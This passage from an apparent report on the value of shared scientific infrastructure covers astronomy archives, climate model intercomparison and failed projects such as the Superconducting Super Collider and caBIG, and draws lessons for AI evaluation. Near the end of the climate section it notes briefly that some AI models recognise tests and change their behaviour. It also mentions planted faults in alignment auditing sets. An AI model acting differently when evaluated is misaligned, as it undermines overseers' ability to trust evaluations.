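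Old data stay useful partly because most of the sky changes slowly. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the US archive, highlights the International Ultraviolet Explorer, a satellite that engineers switched off in 1996. Papers based on its data still receive about 9,000 citations a year, barely fewer than 30 years ago (STScI, 2026). But citing a 1985 paper is not a new use of the archive, and astronomers now publish far more papers that could cite it. New analyses are much less common. De Marchi reports that around 100 papers a year use data from this satellite and two others that stopped working in the 1990s.

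Archives matter most to astronomers with few other ways to get data. Peek, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Archives Maximize Scientific Accessibility*, studied papers that used data from Hubble and two other NASA telescopes. About two thirds of the papers from institutions that had published least with a telescope were archival, meaning they used data from other teams' observations, compared with one third at the institutions that had published most. In countries with low incomes per person, the share was 80 to 90%. The number of archival papers by these astronomers also grew much faster than the number of papers from their own teams' observations, which suggests that the high share doesn't only reflect how rarely they won observing time.

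### The Sloan Digital Sky Survey

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, named after the foundation that paid for about a quarter of it, began observing in 1998 with a 2.5-metre telescope in New Mexico. The telescope's mirror is small for research, but the telescope captures a wide area of sky at once. By 2018 the survey had mapped a third of the sky and measured the distances to more than four million galaxies. Astronomers used it to measure the expansion of the universe more precisely and find small companion galaxies of the Milky Way and some of the most distant quasars, which are galaxy centres lit up by black holes.

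According to the survey's own account, *20th anniversary of first light for SDSS telescope* (2018), the builders knew that they could not exploit all the data themselves. They also could not list every use in advance, so they wrote down 20 typical questions an astronomer might ask and designed the database to answer them. One was a search for possible gravitational lenses, objects whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. *The World Wide Telescope* reports that each of the 20 ran in under ten minutes. Because the database accepted any question written in a standard query language, it also served astronomers whose questions were not on the list. Users submitted 16 million queries of their own between 2001 and 2006, according to *SkyServer Traffic Report* (Singh, Gray and colleagues, 2006).

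By 2018 almost 10,000 astronomers had worked with the survey's data and published more than 8,000 papers. For 2019, Peek and colleagues give a figure of more than 17,000 papers that mention the survey in their abstracts. Some of those may only refer to its results, but a search of abstracts also misses papers that used the survey just to choose what to observe. The survey is still running and made its 20th public release in July 2026.

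The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is Sloan's most ambitious successor. It began a ten-year survey on 29 June 2026, and the first full annual release is expected by the end of June 2028, according to Rubin Observatory's *Early Science Program*. Its access rules are less open than Sloan's. Alerts about objects that move or change brightness are public, but for two years only scientists at US institutions, scientists in Chile, and named individuals elsewhere can use the annual releases. They may work on any subject. Under its data policy, the observatory will not itself provide access to outsiders even after the two years. These limits give other countries a reason to contribute in return for access, but they may reduce the benefit that Peek and colleagues found for poorer countries.

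### From paper counts to value

Alex Szalay, who helped build the Sloan archive, made the step from papers to money explicit. Szalay, in *Lessons from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*, started from a typical US astronomy grant of $300,000 over three years, which might produce one paper a year. That suggests $100,000 per paper:

9,000 papers × $100,000 = $900 million

Szalay judged the survey cost-effective because it had cost about $200 million, less than the $900 million he got by counting 9,000 papers at $100,000 each. But $100,000 is the cost of producing a paper, not a measure of its value. If researchers did spend that much on each paper, the $900 million is a further cost of the research, and the calculation includes no benefits.

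Papers also differ greatly in importance. In the US archive, the most cited tenth of papers receive half of all citations, and the least cited half receive a tenth. A count of 37,000 papers is therefore a poor measure of how many discoveries the archive made possible. Most of these usage studies also come from employees of the archives or agencies concerned, who have an interest in showing heavy use.

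Reuse is cheap partly because someone has already paid for the observing. Szalay estimated that keeping the Sloan data available costs about $500,000 a year, or 0.25% of the survey's cost. As with the Protein Data Bank, the low running cost is a good reason to keep the archive open, but it doesn't show that a new survey would be worth its price.

The archive studies also don't show what astronomers would have done without the archives. Many would have written different papers, using other telescopes or theory. Unlike Furman and Stern's study of cell lines, the archive studies have no comparison group.

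Hubble's records contain some evidence on whether planning for reuse helps. The telescope's "Treasury" programmes get large amounts of observing time on condition that they serve many purposes and produce finished data for others. The median Treasury programme led to 80 papers, compared with 15 for other large programmes. Per orbit of observing time, the medians were 0.44 and 0.13 papers. Planning for reuse probably explains part of this gap, but Shaw and colleagues also moved a few early successes, including the Hubble Deep Field, into the Treasury group. Very small programmes did better still, at 0.67 papers per orbit, so a funder shouldn't assume that larger programmes are always more productive.

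### The streetlight effect

A heavily used dataset could even reduce the chance of a major discovery. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how sensible researchers could search where data are already available, like the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

In the paper's model, people choose twice among projects of unknown value. After the first round, everyone sees the value of each project that someone tried. Several people can pick the same project without reducing its value to each of them. One example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

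With no data, the five people spread out and test all five projects, then switch to the best one:

chance of finding a project worth 15 = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Each person can expect about 14.6 over the two rounds. Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice guarantees 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, a total of 11.4. Everyone therefore picks the known project, and nobody finds one worth 15. A lone explorer would lose 0.6 on average, and each of the other four would gain 1.8 from seeing the result, but people who care only about their own payoff ignore the others' gains.

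Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in which groups of five searched five mountains for gems. These are the results when players could share a mountain without penalty:

| What players knew at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Found the best gem, when a diamond was present | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
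| Location of a low-value gem | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Location of a medium-value gem | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Location of a diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Knowing about a medium-value gem more than halved the chance of finding a diamond, but it reduced earnings only slightly, because the known gem was still worth a fair amount. The lower chance of finding the best option matters most when that option is worth far more than the second best.

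The study then examined research on the genetic causes of disease. By 1982, scientists had a moderately promising candidate gene for Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, but they did not identify the real cause until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disorder, found only weak leads, but scientists then searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

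Hoelzemann and colleagues found that, across thousands of diseases, those with a medium-value lead by 2000 were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. These figures are from the study's main table; its summary gives 16 points and 2.8 years. Some diseases may have no single important gene to find, which would produce the same pattern. But the delay remained when the researchers looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019.

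They also used the fact that scientists tend to study genes shared with mice first, because the experiments are cheaper. Whether those genes are medium-value leads for a given disease is partly luck. This method gave a far larger effect, a fall of 60 points, but that number is hard to take at face value because the comparison group included diseases that had already had their breakthrough by 2000.

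Data help when they reveal the best option and do little harm when they reveal a poor one. Competition also weakens the streetlight effect. The effect disappeared in the experiment when only the first player to choose a mountain earned anything, and it had no clear effect on breakthroughs for the diseases with the most researchers. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", datasets that cover a whole field, such as the human genome or Landsat's satellite images of the Earth. AlphaFold's predictions fit this description, and biologists shifted towards neglected proteins after their release.

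Sloan was closer to a floodlight than Hubble's archive is, because it recorded everything bright enough in its part of the sky, while Hubble mostly observes targets that a panel has approved. The effect may be weaker in astronomy anyway, because the model concerns data that reveal a project's value, and astronomers often can't tell what an image is worth until they have analysed it.

Alignment datasets may be more prone to this problem. If a shared set of models contains 14 planted behaviours, as AuditBench does, researchers can make publishable progress on those 14 while nobody looks for more dangerous faults outside the set. A funder could reduce this risk by changing the planted behaviours regularly, as CASP changes its proteins, and by paying a bonus to the first team that finds a new kind of fault.

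## Shared evaluation when the truth arrives late: climate model intercomparison

ImageNet's organisers had the right labels before each contest, and CASP's organisers usually get the measured structures within months. Climate scientists may wait decades to find out whether a projection was right. Since about 1990 they have run different models through the same experiments and shared the output, so they can learn something about the models' quality in the meantime.

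A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It divides the Earth into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and radiation to calculate how conditions in each cell change over time. The cells are usually too large to represent individual clouds, so modellers use simplified formulas, called parameterisations, for what happens inside each cell.

Modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts because the results depend on an assumed path of emissions. If emissions turn out differently, even a perfect model will give the wrong temperature. Natural variation also hides the effect of emissions over short periods. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) left a 2007 projection out of its main analysis because ten years of later temperatures were not enough to judge it.

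### From AMIP to CMIP7

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began around 1990. Every group simulated 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and the same sunlight and carbon dioxide level. Differences in the output therefore came from the atmospheric models, and researchers could compare each model with what had happened. By 1995, 31 groups had taken part, almost the entire field, according to Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*.

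AMIP could not explore future climate because it fixed the state of the ocean in advance. CMIP, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, dates from 1995 and compares models that simulate the ocean and atmosphere together. Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, trace its growth:

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
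| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39,000 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 million |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 million |

The organisers skipped the number 4 so that CMIP's phase numbers would match the report numbers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's reports have relied heavily on CMIP. The third phase was the first to let any researcher or student use the data, about 14 years after AMIP began.

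The seventh phase is now under way. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expected more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data, with the first arriving by the summer. *All things CMIP7* (2026), from the European project EERIE, describes a November seminar on results from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international climate research programme, plans a three-day workshop in January 2027 to analyse the new simulations, about two months before the IPCC's 15 March deadline for research papers.

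### How the comparison works

1. CMIP's organisers define the experiments and recommend common input data, such as past greenhouse gas levels, volcanic eruptions and changes in land use.
2. Each modelling centre runs a small compulsory set of experiments.
3. Centres choose which optional experiments to add.
4. They convert the output to a shared format and publish it in an open archive.
5. Researchers anywhere can download and analyse it.

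*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the compulsory runs. One holds conditions at their 1850 levels for about 400 years to show how much the model's climate drifts and varies on its own. Another suddenly quadruples carbon dioxide and follows the result for 300 years. Such a sudden rise is unrealistic, but a large, simple change makes differences between models easy to see. Researchers also use this run to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A third run raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, and a historical run covers 1850 to 2021.

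The optional runs include projections of future climate. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that range from a rollback of climate policy to rapid cuts in emissions. CMIP has asked centres to run the highest scenario and one of the lowest first, so that groups studying floods, crops or ice sheets can start with the extremes.

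The shared format fixes details such as the name and units of each variable (surface temperature is always "ts"), so one program can read the output of every model. Like the Protein Data Bank's file format, it took years of work by people who mostly had other jobs. It also moved effort from users to the modelling centres, which had to rewrite their output to match it.

### Who pays, and what the centres gain

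The US Department of Energy gave AMIP a permanent team and computer time at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Durack and colleagues report that the computer time attracted 12 international groups. AMIP gave many participants their first chance to simulate more than one year.

Today each country mostly pays for its own models. In Germany, for instance, the national weather service coordinates a joint contribution with six partners, according to DKRZ (2025), the country's climate computing centre. The European Space Agency hosts a small central office for CMIP. But Dunne and colleagues say that CMIP lacks structural funding for the people who prepare inputs, run models and maintain the archive. These people depend on intermittent national research money. Even CLIVAR's workshop organisers were still looking for travel money for two of their three sites.

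The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science* summarises a critique by Bjorn Stevens, one of the institute's directors. He says CMIP has become an almost routine service built on research facilities, at an estimated total cost of $3 billion.

Modelling centres join CMIP voluntarily. They don't have to design their own experiments, they see how their model compares with others, and outside researchers look for its faults. They also gain a place in the IPCC's reports. But the centres do most of the work, while the people who analyse the data get much of the credit. CMIP7's guidance recommends including data providers as co-authors, especially on early papers, and citing their datasets.

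The work can crowd out other research, as CMIP5 did at some centres. CMIP6 then asked for 2,062 variables across its experiments, after separate scientific communities had each added their own requests, and many centres rushed to finish in time for the IPCC report. CMIP7 keeps a compulsory core, marks a limited set of optional runs as urgent, and lets other projects set their own timetables. This should ease the pressure, though centres that want to appear in the next IPCC report still have a deadline.

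### Substitutes for an answer key

The most obvious test of a model is whether it reproduces the past, and a model that fails has a fault worth investigating. Dunne and colleagues note that recent sea temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of, or outside, the range that CMIP6 models simulated.

Success is harder to interpret because modellers know the historical record when they tune a model, adjusting poorly known settings until the output looks realistic. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues give the example of changing the speed at which ice crystals fall through clouds, which can correct the planet's overall energy balance even if the original error lay elsewhere. The model then gets the right answer for the wrong reason, and it may become inaccurate when the climate changes. It helps to test the model on data that nobody used for tuning, but modellers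 may still know roughly what those data show.

Researchers also look for agreement between models. If models with different designs all project that a region will become drier, the result is less likely to come from one team's mistake. But CMIP uses whichever models the centres had available, rather than a set chosen to cover every plausible possibility, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the spread of their projections.

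Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share code. Many CMIP models descend from a few older ones, so several can inherit the same error and appear to confirm it independently. But models that share code can still produce different results. CESM2 and NorESM2 have very similar atmospheric components, yet CESM2 has a climate sensitivity of 5.2°C and one version of NorESM2 has 2.5°C. Shared ancestry is therefore a poor measure of how independent two models are.

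A third approach makes use of the disagreements. An emergent constraint is a relationship, across many models, between something scientists can observe now and a quantity they want to know about the future:

future quantity ≈ a + b × present quantity

Here a and b describe the line that best fits the models. Suppose models in which snow retreats quickly each spring also lose more snow as the planet warms. If the models' projected losses range from 10% to 30%, and only the models near 20% match the spring retreat that satellites observe, 20% becomes the best estimate.

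This approach works best with a wide range of models, so even a model with an unlikely projection can be useful. But the relationship comes from the models, and it could fail in the real world if they all leave out the same process. Among thousands of variables, some will also correlate with future warming by chance. A constraint is more convincing when physics explains why the two quantities should be related.

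### How old projections turned out

Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970 with the temperatures observed afterwards. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the projection's final year if that came earlier. This is close to CASP's blind assessment, because the modellers could not have tuned their models to temperatures that nobody had yet measured.

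Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming. Four projected too much and three too little. Some of these errors came from wrong assumptions about emissions, so Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing, the extra energy that human activity traps:

implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

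Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from 2 watts per square metre of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.75°C after 1.5 watts per square metre. The projected warming was a third too high because the assumed forcing was a third too high. A doubling of carbon dioxide produces 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the projection and the observations both imply about 1.85°C of warming for a doubling. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

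This is good evidence that climate models can predict global warming, but the count of 14 overstates it somewhat because several projections came from the same model with different emissions. A projection also counted as "consistent" if its difference from observations was within the margin of error, which is an easier test when the margin is wide. Some of the models from the 1970s got the temperature about right because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them too sensitive, and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low.

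The study covers only average global temperature, and a model can get that right but still be wrong about rainfall in a particular region. By the time the study evaluated the models, newer ones had replaced virtually all of them, so the results mainly support confidence in the physics and methods that later models inherited.

### Models that warm too fast

Some CMIP6 models simulated more past warming than scientists had observed. A plain average of all the models would have carried this error into projections. Partly for this reason, the IPCC's sixth assessment relied less on the raw spread of models and combined the models' results with observations and simpler models. Other researchers have weighted individual models according to how well they match observations and how much they resemble other models.

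The choice of weights can change the average projection substantially. Suppose three models project warming of 3°C, 3°C and 6°C, and the first two are nearly identical. The plain average is 4°C. Counting the similar pair as one model raises it to 4.5°C. If the third model then gets a quarter of the pair's combined weight because it matches the past climate poorly, the average falls to 3.6°C.

CMIP7's planners considered saving computing time by choosing models in advance, but decided against it because they could not know how a new model would respond until someone had run it. A model that warms too fast may still simulate other things well, and Dunne and colleagues point to studies in which the differences in overall quality between models shrank as researchers added more measures. CMIP7 therefore accepts all models that complete the compulsory runs and leaves users to select or weight them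 afterwards. A new tool, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, will publish standard comparisons with observations alongside the data.

That will help, because many users know little about how the models work. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues reviewed 280 papers that used CMIP5 data and found that 98 tried to explain the models' results, but none looked in detail at the parameterisations behind them. They conclude that open data made research more efficient but encouraged people to treat models as black boxes, and that researchers almost never use CMIP results to improve the models. They also argue that CMIP drew effort towards the most complex models and away from simpler ones that might explain more.

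### What carries over to AI models

Some parts of this system already have counterparts in AI. The evaluation tools Inspect and Project Moonshot serve much the same purpose as CMIP's shared format. Computer time drew groups into AMIP, and the proposal that AI companies pool computing resources would create a similar incentive, although it would attract small laboratories more than the leading companies. CMIP7's advice for new comparison projects would also suit AI: projects should state what the experiment is meant to find out, try it on one model first, and rank the tests so that groups with few resources can run only the most important.

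Agreement between AI models would need the same caution as agreement between climate models, since developers often use similar designs and overlapping training data.

Other parts of the climate precedent apply less well to AI. A climate model gives the same output whether or not anyone is evaluating it, while some AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Most developers of climate models are public bodies, such as weather services and national laboratories, which lose little when an outsider finds a fault. An AI company could lose customers over a bad result, so it has a stronger reason to stay out of a voluntary comparison or to publish only favourable results.

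## Infrastructure that failed or was abandoned

Most of the projects examined so far opened, found users and produced results, which is why advocates cite them. But a funder doesn't know in advance whether a new dataset or facility will succeed, so the expected return is an average over successes and failures. Leaving out the failures is an error called survivorship bias.

### How failures change the average

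The correction is simple if the failures are known:

average return = (share of money spent on successes × return on successes) + (share spent on failures × return on failures)

Suppose a list contains five successes, each of which cost £100 million and returned £300 million, a ratio of 3 to 1. Five failures also cost £100 million each but returned only £20 million each. Adding them to the list cuts the average to 1.6 to 1. If the funder had stopped each failure after spending £20 million, and each had returned £4 million, the average would be about 2.5 to 1. The return therefore depends on both how often funders back failures and how soon they recognise them.

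Survivorship bias matters most when the claimed return is modest. In the economists' main estimate, the LHC had benefits of €16.4 billion and costs of €13.5 billion. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Superconducting Super Collider before cancelling it in 1993. With the LHC study's 3% discount rate and the 2013 exchange rate, that is roughly €2.7 billion. If the cancelled collider brought no benefits, the return on the two together is:

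16.4 ÷ (13.5 + 2.7) ≈ 1.01

Zero is too low an estimate of the American project's benefits, because the project trained people and paid suppliers. Even so, the loss from one cancelled project could offset most of the net gain from the one that succeeded.

A proper correction would need the failure rate for scientific infrastructure in general, but the evidence on that is poor. Large cost overruns are easy to find, but mostly in projects that became notorious. Official figures can also understate spending. Officials at the US National Cancer Institute said they had spent $200 million on a data network called caBIG, but The Cancer Letter's *How NCI's Plans for Software Giveaway Sank In Scientific and Legal Disputes* (2011) reported that the real total exceeded $350 million.

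The evidence on biological databases is better. Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), in *Longevity of Biological Databases*, traced 326 of them over 18 years and found that more than 60% had disappeared. Disappearance is an imperfect measure of failure, because some closed databases had probably served their purpose or passed their data to a larger one, and a database can stay online for years with few users and no updates.

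### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring in Texas, with nearly three times the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Its main aim was to find the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives particles their mass.

Riordan (2016), who co-wrote a history of the Superconducting Super Collider, argues that the project was too large and expensive for one country. The Reagan administration had launched it to restore American leadership in particle physics, which made it hard to recruit other countries as equal partners. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, planners had expected $2.6 billion in outside funds, but the foreign money never came. The official cost estimates left out about $500 million for detectors and $400 million for running the laboratory before it was finished.

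The chosen site also required a new laboratory and a new staff, which Riordan and his colleagues estimate added about $2 billion to the cost compared with building next to Fermilab, an existing laboratory near Chicago. Physicists clashed with engineers from the defence industry over how to manage the work, and the project had no working system for controlling costs and schedules until 1992. It had to compete for money in Congress every year, and prominent physicists from other fields spoke against it.

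CERN had an experienced staff and built the LHC in an existing tunnel. Its governing council represented the member states and protected the project from annual votes. The LHC's cost still rose from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs, but the project survived, and physicists found the Higgs boson while running the collider at about half its design energy. A smaller American collider might therefore have been enough to find it. Riordan calls the American design's higher energy mainly a political choice, though he admits that the physicists could not have known how heavy the particle would be.

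Little remained of the American project. Workers had dug about 30 kilometres of tunnel, according to APS's *October 1993*. The tunnel was still empty when Robinson reviewed Riordan's book in *The great high-energy write-off* (2015).

### caBIG

The Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid (caBIG) began in 2004 as a way for American cancer researchers to share data. It grew into a collection of more than 70 software tools, and its regular annual budget rose from about $15 million to more than $47 million.

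Outside scientists interviewed 59 people from 46 institutions for the National Cancer Institute's review of the programme, *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011). Both supporters and critics said that the original aim was good, but that the programme had become too large and complex and that few people used most of what it produced.

caBIG's staff had asked potential users what they wanted. They visited 49 cancer centres at the start, and the most common requests were for staff and for tools to manage clinical data. The programme then spent at least $50 million on software for clinical trials. Of the 51 centres using any caBIG tools, only 8 had its clinical tools in regular use by one of the programme's own counts. Another count gave 15. Many large centres had already spent millions of dollars on commercial systems and had no reason to switch, while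 other centres found caBIG's software incomplete, full of errors or hard to adapt.

caGRID, a tool meant to connect the centres' data and computers, had even less success. It cost at least $8.9 million, and only 7 of the 51 centres regularly used caBIG's infrastructure tools. The University of Chicago helped develop caGRID but reported that it did not use the tool. The reviewers concluded that advances in technology, rather than the needs of cancer research, had set the programme's goals.

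Contractors made many of the decisions, and managing the programme and its contracts took 25 to 30% of the money. To move quickly, the institute had skipped its usual scientific review of new projects. That review might have shown earlier that the users didn't want the software.

Some of caBIG was worth keeping. Most electronic systems for managing cancer trials, including commercial ones, adopted its standard vocabularies. Researchers also liked caTissue, which tracked tissue samples, partly because it had little commercial competition. Another popular tool, GenePattern, was already well established when caBIG paid $1.8 million to make it compatible with the network. By contrast, caBIG spent $9.3 million developing caArray, a tool for gene data that most of the active genome researchers interviewed did not use.

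The reviewers concluded that tools from successful academic projects did better than those caBIG started itself. This lesson is useful, but the comparison has its own survivorship bias. GenePattern was already popular, while most of the academic tools that nobody wanted had disappeared before caBIG could adopt them. A funder that supports only proven tools relies on others to pay for the early failures.

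The reviewers recommended an immediate halt to most software development. *Future Under Review for caBIG and NCI's Informatics Strategy* (Proffitt, 2012) reported that the programme was still operating a year later, under an interim director who was working on a new plan.

### The National Children's Study

In 2000 the US Congress authorised a study that would follow 100,000 children from before birth to the age of 21. Researchers hoped to learn how chemicals, family circumstances and other influences affect conditions such as asthma and autism. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed the study in December 2014, after spending $1.3 billion. The pilot had enrolled about 5,000 children, according to NIH's *National Children's Study (NCS)*. That is about $260,000 per child, although much of the money went on planning and preparation.

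Undark's *The Death of the National Children's Study* (2016) describes repeated changes to the study's design. Some scientists wanted to select households across the country so that the children would represent the whole population, while others wanted to recruit mothers at clinics, which was cheaper. Deciding on the household method took two years and a million dollars. Recruiters began visiting homes in 2009, but the selected areas had fewer births than expected. The managers added other methods within months and eventually gave up on household recruitment.

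The estimated total cost rose from just under $3 billion in 2001 to more than $7 billion by 2008. Peter Scheidt, the first director, told Undark that he had been advised to keep using the old figure in public. When the higher estimate came out in 2009, members of Congress who had defended the study felt misled.

The scientists also disagreed about what the study was for. The 2007 plan contained hypotheses in 28 areas, but a new director dropped them in 2010 and made the study a general source of data for future questions. Nigel Paneth, who ran one of the research centres, saw this as the main reason for the failure, because a study's design limits the questions it can answer. NIH director Francis Collins supported the change, and so did a National Academy of Sciences panel in its otherwise critical review.

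The Sloan Digital Sky Survey compromised between these two approaches by designing its database around 20 typical questions. Such a compromise was harder for a study of children than for a telescope survey. Researchers cannot measure everything about a child, and a substance they don't measure during pregnancy may be gone by the time someone thinks of a reason to look for it.

The idea was feasible. Undark notes that Denmark, Norway, Japan and the UK had some success with large studies of this kind. NIH kept more than 250,000 samples and other items from the pilot for outside researchers to use. It also started a successor, ECHO, which combines data from many existing groups of children instead of recruiting 100,000 new children.

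### The Human Brain Project

The European Union selected the Human Brain Project for funding in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project's best-known aim, promoted by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, was to simulate a human brain on a computer. It also planned shared data and computing services for neuroscientists.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission about the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more later signed it. They argued that the project was too narrow and badly governed, and objected to a plan that removed much of the research on cognition from its core. The signatories threatened to boycott the project unless the Commission dealt with their concerns. They were among the infrastructure's intended users, so their opposition was a serious practical problem as well as a scientific disagreement.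 A mediation committee accepted much of the criticism in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and priorities.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million, without achieving its most famous goal of simulating a whole human brain. It had some success as shared infrastructure, producing detailed brain atlases and EBRAINS, a service that still gives researchers access to data and simulation tools.

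### The Protein Structure Initiative

The Protein Structure Initiative is the hardest of the five projects to judge. NIH started it in 2000 to determine protein structures on a production line. Biologists usually chose proteins they already had questions about, but the initiative looked for proteins unlike any whose structure was known. Each new structure could then serve as a template for computer models of related proteins.

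NIH had planned to spend $600 million over ten years on the Protein Structure Initiative, according to Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. The cost passed $750 million by 2010. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* puts average spending at about $70 million a year, which would total about $1 billion by the time the initiative ended in 2015.

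The initiative succeeded at producing protein structures. Its supporters told Science (2008) that the cost of a structure had fallen from about $250,000 to $66,000. The initiative supplied about 40% of the new structures that differed substantially from those already known. But in 2007 an outside panel concluded that its large centres were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". The panel's chair, Janet Smith, said the number of structures was "not providing a boon to biology". Many of the proteins had no known function, and models based on their structures were often not detailed enough to reveal one.

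The biologist Gregory Petsko argued that the same money could have paid for a few hundred researchers to study proteins of known importance. The initiative's defenders replied that its structures would become more useful with time. Jeremy Berg, who ran the NIH institute responsible, also doubted that other structural biologists would gain much from closing the initiative. The money would return to the institute's general budget, so the share going to individual structural biology grants might rise only from 6.3% to 6.7%.

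NIH announced in 2013 that it would wind down the Protein Structure Initiative, which ended in 2015. AlphaFold 2, which succeeded in 2020, was trained partly on protein structures the initiative had produced.

### How much the initiative contributed to AlphaFold

*Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) puts the initiative's total at more than 9,400 structures, but the paper's list of the largest programmes includes only about 6,900 from the initiative's centres. According to *Structural biology*, the Protein Data Bank held more than 170,000 structures when AlphaFold 2 was trained, so the initiative's share was about 4 to 5.5%.

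That understates its contribution, because many structures in the archive are near copies of others. By 2010 the initiative had produced about 4,800 structures, of which 85%, or about 4,100, were of proteins that did not closely resemble any with a known structure. Work on *DeepFold*, a later prediction system, sorted the archive's proteins by similarity in 2022 and found 31,911 distinct ones. By this rough calculation, the initiative was first to supply a structure for about 13% of them. The two sources define similarity differently, and the figure leaves out the initiative's last five years.

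AlphaFold would probably still have worked without the initiative's structures, since OpenFold's developers came close to its accuracy by training on about 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains. Other laboratories would also have determined some of them eventually. But the random samples included some of the initiative's unusual proteins, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what would have happened without them. The initiative also developed faster methods that other laboratories adopted, and nobody has estimated how many structures those methods added.

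Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, view Protein 3000, a similar Japanese project, more favourably. They argue that critics judged it too hastily, because deep learning later depended on the wide range of structures in the archive. Standley worked at the archive's Japanese centre while the project was contributing structures to the archive, and he and his colleagues credit the project with a benefit that came from the whole archive. Still, they have a point about timing, because these projects aimed to obtain enough structures for computers to model the rest, and computers can now do that for most single proteins.

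### When to judge a project

The 2007 panel had to advise, using what it knew at the time, on whether another $80 million a year would do more good in this programme than elsewhere. AlphaFold's success, which the programme's defenders now cite, doesn't show that the panel was wrong, since a smaller or different programme might have given AlphaFold nearly as much useful data.

But anyone judging the initiative after seven years would also have missed some benefits. The biologist David Baker told Science in 2008 that the initiative's structures were helping his group design new proteins, a use he thought nobody had planned. Baker shared a Nobel Prize for protein design in 2024.

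Anyone can defend a project by saying it's too early to tell, so a funder needs a way to decide which projects deserve more time. One reasonable approach is to set separate dates for judging what a project has delivered and whether people use it. The case for waiting was much stronger for the Protein Structure Initiative than for caBIG. After seven years, the Initiative was delivering structures in a standard format, at a falling cost, to an archive that would preserve them. After about the same time, many cancer centres had tried caBIG's tools and rejected them.

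### Sorting the causes

The five causes below account for most of what went wrong, but some successful projects had the same weaknesses:

| Cause | Clearest failures or disputes | A success with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed users | caBIG's clinical software, Human Brain Project | ImageNet, which attracted little interest at first |
| Design before need | caGRID | Protein structures that later trained AlphaFold |
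| Goals that grew | caBIG, National Children's Study | CMIP6, the climate model comparison, which asked for 2,062 variables |
| Rival fields competing for the budget | Superconducting Super Collider, Protein Structure Initiative | LHC, whose planners had to satisfy other European scientists |
| Loss of upkeep funding | Biological databases | CASP, which nearly closed in 2025 |

None of these weaknesses guaranteed failure, but size and cost made some of them more dangerous. Labelling was cheap, so ImageNet's team could finish a dataset that few people wanted and keep it available until users came. caBIG's software needed constant repairs and updates, so every year without users added to its cost. The Superconducting Super Collider would have had almost no value until nearly all of it had been paid for.

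The failures also show that the seven candidate conditions for high returns are incomplete, because they mostly concern whether infrastructure is beneficial once it exists. The Superconducting Super Collider had a fixed target, since the laws of physics weren't going to change, and thousands of physicists wanted to use it, but it failed because the United States never finished building it. A funder also has to estimate the chance that a project will be finished, and multiply the expected benefit of the finished project by that chance.

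### Upkeep after the launch

Upkeep is easy to underestimate because it brings few discoveries a funder can announce. caBIG's planners expected its users to take over the costs eventually, but the reviewers found the institute had taken on maintenance it could not afford. In the National Children's Study, much of the $7 billion estimate was for managing data and storing samples over decades. The Protein Data Bank is far cheaper to maintain relative to what it holds.

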